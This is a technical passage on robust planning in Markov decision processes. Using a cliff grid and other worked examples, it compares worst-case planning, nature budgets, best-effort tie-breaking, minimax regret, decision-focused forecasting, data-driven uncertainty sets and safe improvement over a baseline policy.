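The *price of robustness* is the extra expected cost of a robust policy when the nominal model is correct. On the cliff grid with a nominal slip probability of 0.001, the edge path has an expected cost of 13.93 and the detour has a cost of 15, so the price of robustness is 1.07 per run. If the slip probability is really 0.01, the detour's expected cost is 6.93 lower than the edge path's.

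### How the price grows with the uncertainty set

Widening the interval of slip probabilities upwards from 0.001 causes no loss at first, because the robust planner still follows the edge. When the top of the interval passes the break-even point, the planner switches to the detour and the loss jumps to 1.07. Widening the interval further doesn't change the loss, because the planner keeps taking the detour. On a map with several possible detours, the loss would usually rise in several smaller jumps.

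A low price can also mean that the planner has gained no protection. With no slips in the nominal model, the full contamination set at $R = 0.01$ has a price of 0 only because the robust planner stays on the edge. At $R = 0.25$, the planner steps off the cliff on the first move, and the price is 87.

An engineer can choose partial protection. If the slip probability may be as high as 0.01 and the engineer accepts a worst-case cost of 17 instead of 15, the agent can take the edge path on 29% of runs, chosen at random. This lowers the expected cost in the nominal model from 15 to 14.69. On this grid, each move saved in the nominal model adds about 6.5 to the worst-case cost.

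### Nature is not an adversary

The main objection to robust planning is that it prepares for an adversary when the agent has none. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't depend on the drone's policy, so a planner that considers only the worst wind may be too cautious.

The guarantee of robust planning holds whenever the true model lies in the set, even if the world isn't hostile. But the planner also uses the worst case to choose the policy, and the objection that it treats the world as hostile has force there. The planner will take a route that is slightly better in the worst model even if that route is much worse in all the others.

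The objection is stronger for long tasks, because a little pessimism at every move adds up, as it did for Buffet and Aberdeen's car.

### Limiting how often the worst can happen

One remedy is to give nature a budget. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément describes, nature follows the nominal probabilities except on at most $k$ moves of each run. (CVaR of the total cost also gives nature a budget, but that one limits how much more likely a whole run can become.)

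The planner adds the number of deviations nature has left, $j$, to the state. Written for costs, with $\bar P$ for the nominal probabilities, the update is

$$V_j(s) \leftarrow \min_a \max\Bigl\{\sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\bigl[c + \gamma V_j(s')\bigr],\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\bigl[c + \gamma V_{j-1}(s')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

In the first term nature does not deviate, and in the second it uses one deviation from its budget. When $j = 0$, only the first term remains. The table of values is $k+1$ times as large as before, so a budget of two on the cliff grid requires 111 values instead of 37.

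Suppose the slip probability beside the cliff is normally 0.001, and nature can raise it to 0.01 on a limited number of moves. The detour always lowers the return by 15.

| Moves on which nature may raise the slip probability | Edge path, worst-case cost | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.93 | edge path |
| 1 | 14.80 | edge path |
| 2 | 15.66 | detour |
| 10 | 21.93 | detour |

Nature's deviations do the most harm in the last cells beside the cliff, because a fall there spares the agent the fewest remaining moves. Two deviations are enough to change the route, so the budget makes little practical difference here unless the engineer is sure there will be at most one.

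A budget helps more when mishaps accumulate. In the earlier puddle example, an adversary that could make all ten puddles certain raised the extra cost from 5 to 100. If it can make only two of them certain, the extra cost is 24.

Grand-Clément points out a practical weakness in the model. The best policy may depend on how much of the budget nature has used, but an agent normally sees only where it lands. It can recognise a deviation if it lands somewhere the nominal model rules out, but if it passes a cliff cell safely, it can't tell whether the slip probability was 0.001 or 0.01. This doesn't affect the results in the table, because the agent chooses its route before nature has used any of the budget.

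A more general version, called *k-rectangularity*, covers the steady wind in the corridor example. It applies to runs of limited length that never return to a state, and it requires that only a few different sets of possible futures can remain, whatever the agent has learned so far. The corridor has three: a north wind, a south wind and, before the first move, either one. A planner that tracks which set applies finds the true worst-case chance of a fall, 4.9%, instead of 9.6%. This again assumes that the agent finds out which way the wind blew on each move.

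Linking the moves together doesn't always reduce the pessimism. Suppose every move's probabilities are a known mixture of a few uncertain distributions, which all moves share. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst case is just as bad as if these distributions could vary separately for every state and action. This is because one choice of the shared distributions is the worst everywhere. If rewards do depend on the next state, even evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard.

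### Choosing between equally robust policies

Sometimes a planner can reduce its pessimism without giving up any of the guarantee. Several policies may have the same worst-case cost but different costs in other models. *Best-Effort Policies* says that one policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the set and better in at least one. A *best-effort* policy is one that no other policy dominates. The paper proves that every problem with an s-rectangular set has a policy that is both robustly optimal and best-effort, and finds one as follows:

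1. Run robust value iteration and keep all the policies with the best worst-case value. If there is only one, stop.
2. Among these, keep the policies with the best value under their most favourable model. If there is only one, stop.
3. Take any remaining policy and find its worst and best models. Keep the policies that do best in that worst model and, among those, the ones that do best in that best model.
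4. In each state, keep the actions whose value improves fastest as the model moves from the worst one towards the best one. If a tie remains, keep those whose value drops most slowly as the model moves back from the best one.

Comparing the slopes of two policies' values can rule out dominance. Along a straight line between two models that differ only in one state's probabilities, a policy's value is a ratio of two linear functions. Two policies with equal values and slopes at both ends therefore have equal values all along the line. If the line also passes through the interior of the set of models, neither policy can dominate the other.

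The experiments use slippery grids in which each direction has two actions. One slips with a fixed probability $p$, and the other with a probability between $q$ and $p$. They are equally good in the worst case, but the second is never worse and may be better. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes, tends to keep the first robustly optimal action it finds. When the fixed-probability action came first in the code, PRISM chose the better action in only about a fifth of the states, but with the tie-break it did so in all of them.

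The running times below are for grids where the fixed action comes first. The paper tested the slope comparison only in its own program.

| Program | States | Robust value iteration | With step 2 | With slopes instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 900 | 2.1 s | 4.0 s | – |
| PRISM | 10,000 | 48.9 s | 54.4 s | – |
| The paper's own | 400 | 49.5 s | 83.4 s | 50.1 s |
| The paper's own | 900 | 163.6 s | 274.4 s | 172.0 s |

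Comparing slopes adds only 5% to the running time at 900 states, but the extra time rose from 0.6 to 8.4 seconds when the number of states slightly more than doubled. On much larger grids, the comparison could become the slowest part of the computation.

The paper reports how often the policy picks the better action, but not how many moves this saves. The saving could be large. If the fixed action slips a quarter of the time and the other never slips, an agent that always uses the fixed action needs a third more moves on average than one that always uses the other. The grids don't test safety, however. According to the extended version of *Best-Effort Policies*, obstacles send the agent back to the start, but a slip leaves it in place, so it never slips into one.

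The method also needs exact ties. If the slip probability on the cliff grid can be anything up to 0.0022, the edge path has a worst-case cost of 15.04. The robust planner takes the detour to save 0.04, even though the edge path would be two moves shorter if the agent never slipped. The paper lists near-ties as a next step for research.

### Minimising regret

Another approach is to minimise worst-case *regret* instead of worst-case cost. A policy's regret in a given model is its expected cost minus the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve there. A minimax-regret planner chooses the policy whose largest regret over the set of models is smallest. A model in which every policy does badly has little influence on this choice, but it can determine which policy a robust planner chooses.

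On the cliff grid, suppose the slip probability may be anything from 0 to 0.003.

| | Edge path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the agent never slips | 13 | 15 |
| Cost at a slip probability of 0.003 | 15.77 | 15 |
| Largest regret | 0.77 | 2 |

The robust planner takes the detour, but the regret planner stays on the edge, where its maximum regret is 0.77 rather than 2. The regret planner switches to the detour when the top of the interval reaches about 0.0044, almost the same threshold as for an agent trained on randomly drawn models. The thresholds are close because the edge path's cost rises almost linearly, so its average over the interval is close to the average of its values at the two ends.

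Randomising can reduce regret further. If the agent takes the edge path on 72% of runs, the largest regret falls from 0.77 to 0.55.

Whether the regret planner's choice is better depends on what the engineer is worried about. Two unnecessary moves add as much regret as an increase of 2 in the expected penalty from falls. At a slip probability of 0.003, the agent on the edge falls on 3.0% of runs. An engineer who mainly wants to prevent falls would have to set a higher penalty or use a different criterion.

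Regret is also harder to compute. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (August 2026) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of models. The proof starts from a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each variable becomes a state with the actions "true" and "false", and each condition becomes a model that rewards the agent if one of its choices satisfies the condition. A policy has zero regret in every model only if its choices satisfy all the conditions.

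### Preparing more than one policy

The August 2026 study also considers agents that learn the true model shortly before they set out. A rescue team, for example, may be able to survey a disaster area first but have time to rehearse only a few plans. The study's algorithm divides the possible models into $k$ groups and, for each group, finds the policy whose largest regret across the group's models is smallest. It searches all groupings and policies except those it can prove are no better than the best found so far.

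In the windy grid of 5 rows and 7 columns described earlier, three obstacle cells form a wall across the direct route. Over the five wind models, the best single policy has a largest regret of 0.66, which is less than one move. A policy computed for the average of the models has a largest regret of 1.16, and the best of the five policies made for just one model has 1.22. The obstacles only block the agent, so these figures measure how much it is delayed rather than any danger to it.

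A second policy reduces the regret substantially on this grid, and in every test it helped more than any policy added after it. In the windy grid, one policy can pass north of the wall and the other south, which probably explains much of the gain.

The result for a 4-by-4 Frozen Lake grid is more relevant to hazards. There are seven possible layouts of the holes, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The best single policy had a regret of 1.00, while two policies together had none. One layout has a hole immediately to the left of the goal and another has one immediately above it. Any fixed route enters the goal from one of these sides, so it fails in one of the layouts. (The study describes the ice as slippery, but with its discount factor of 0.999, a regret that rounds to 1.00 is possible only if the agent can reach the goal in six moves every time.)

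Looking at the map before the run solves this problem, which no single plan could have done, however cautious. On the cliff grid, two policies would also be enough for an agent that starts at S, if it knew the slip probability.

### Forecasting the danger

Forecasting the slip probability could lower the cost of robustness, even if the forecast is imperfect. Suppose the slip probability on the cliff grid is 0.001 on 80% of days and 0.01 on the rest. Always taking the detour costs 15, and always taking the edge path costs 15.53 on average. An agent with a perfect forecast would take the detour only on days when the probability is 0.01, at an average cost of 14.14.

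*Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts of this kind on a cliff grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The reward is −1 for each move and −50 for a fall, which also sends the agent back to the start. The weather is either clear or icy in the west, middle or east of the grid, and ice makes slips more likely at certain cells near the cliff. A neural network predicts the slip probabilities from noisy weather measurements, and a planner computes a policy from the prediction.

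The network is usually trained to make its predictions as accurate as possible. *Decision-focused learning* instead trains it to make predictions that lead to good plans. The two aims differ because some errors don't change the plan. In the worked example, predicting a slip probability of 0.0005 when the true value is 0.002 does no harm, because the edge path is better at both values. Predicting 0.002 when the true value is 0.0025 is a smaller error, but it leads to the wrong route.

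Training the network this way requires knowing how a small change in the prediction affects the plan. The method expresses the planning problem as a linear program, whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each cell. As long as the policy stays the same, these frequencies change smoothly with the predicted slip probabilities, so the training algorithm can calculate which way to adjust the network. The frequencies jump when the policy changes, and one variant of the method softens these jumps by averaging the solutions of several randomly simplified versions of the program.

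In an early version of the experiment, the network trained for accuracy had an average regret of 14.75 over ten runs. The decision-focused versions ranged from 14.14 to 7.21, and the lowest came from one that also merged the 48 cells into six overlapping groups.

The improvement probably comes from more cautious plans rather than better forecasts, because the experiment makes a good forecast nearly impossible. In every test the ice is in the middle of the grid, and the measurements for this weather centre on the same values as those for clear weather, which is 15 times as common in training. The agent would therefore follow the cautious plans on clear days too, but Zhao and colleagues don't test the policies in clear weather, so we can't tell how much this caution hurts performance there. They also don't compare the policies with a robust planner.

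### Choosing the size of the set

Without a forecast, the engineer has to decide how much uncertainty to plan for. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give a rule for choosing the size from data. Suppose there are $m$ pairs of state and action, $n$ states and $N$ observations of each pair. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities add up to no more than

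$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N} \log \frac{m\,2^n}{\delta}}$$

for every pair at once. The guarantee covers the whole model, but the sets are very large. With 1,000 clean test moves for each of the cliff grid's 148 pairs, 48 cells and 95% confidence, $e$ is 0.29. Nature can then move a probability of 0.14 from the intended cell to the cliff, from anywhere on the map.

With no observed slips, this set is the full contamination set again. The edge path has a worst-case cost of 92 and the detour 96, so the robust plan stays beside the cliff. A set whose size is statistically sound can therefore still give a dangerous plan, because its shape is wrong.

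It helps to use what the engineer knows about the moves. The table shows how many test moves without a slip each state-action pair needs before the uncertainty set excludes slip probabilities above 0.0021, with 95% confidence across the whole grid.

| Rule | Test moves per pair |
|---|---|
| The rule above, where a move may end in any of 48 cells | 4.7 million |
| The same rule, with only two possible outcomes per move | 1.1 million |
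| Exact calculation for a record without slips | 3,800 |

Most of the difference comes from how fast the sets shrink. Under the general rule, halving the set takes four times as much data. Halving the exact limit for a record without slips takes only twice as much.

The engineer may not need a precise size. It is often easier to compute the robust plan for several sizes and see where it changes. In the cliff grid, the plan from the start changes only once, so the engineer just has to decide whether the data rule out slip probabilities above the break-even point.

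### Improving on a trusted policy

Often an organisation already has a policy that it trusts, and wants to replace it only if the new one is sure to be at least as good. A common test accepts the new policy if its worst-case return is higher than the best-case return of the old one, the *baseline*. This is stricter than necessary, because it judges the two policies in different models. Petrik and colleagues compare them in the same model. Written for costs, with $\pi_B$ for the baseline, their method solves

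$$\min_\pi \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \bigl[\,C(\pi, P) - C(\pi_B, P)\,\bigr]$$

The baseline itself scores 0, so the solution is never worse than the baseline in any model in the set.

In one example, the new policy first takes a reward of 1 and the baseline takes 0. Both then receive the same further reward, either +10 or −10 depending on the model. The common test compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the baseline's best, +10, so it rejects the new policy even though that policy is better by 1 in every model.

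On the cliff grid with slip probabilities from 0 to 0.01, the method keeps whichever route the organisation already uses, because the edge path could be 6.93 worse than the detour and the detour could be 2 worse than the edge path, depending on the slip probability. The method therefore keeps the edge path if that is the baseline, despite the risk of a fall. If data showed that the slip probability was at least 0.003, the detour would be better in every remaining model and the method would switch to it.

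This problem is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets, because the same model must apply to both policies. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the transition probabilities for the baseline's actions as exactly known. Ordinary robust planning can solve the simplified problem. Their justification is that the data often come from running the baseline, so those actions have the most observations.

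The approximate method was tested on a grid that represents a website's customers, with the stage of the visit along one side and the customer's satisfaction along the other. With few observations, the nominal policy could be much worse than the baseline. The approximate method reliably did at least as well as the baseline and improved on it considerably even when the model was poor. However, the grid contains no hazard, and the approximation is most doubtful where there is one, because its safety guarantee depends on the recorded frequencies being right and a short record can easily contain no slips.
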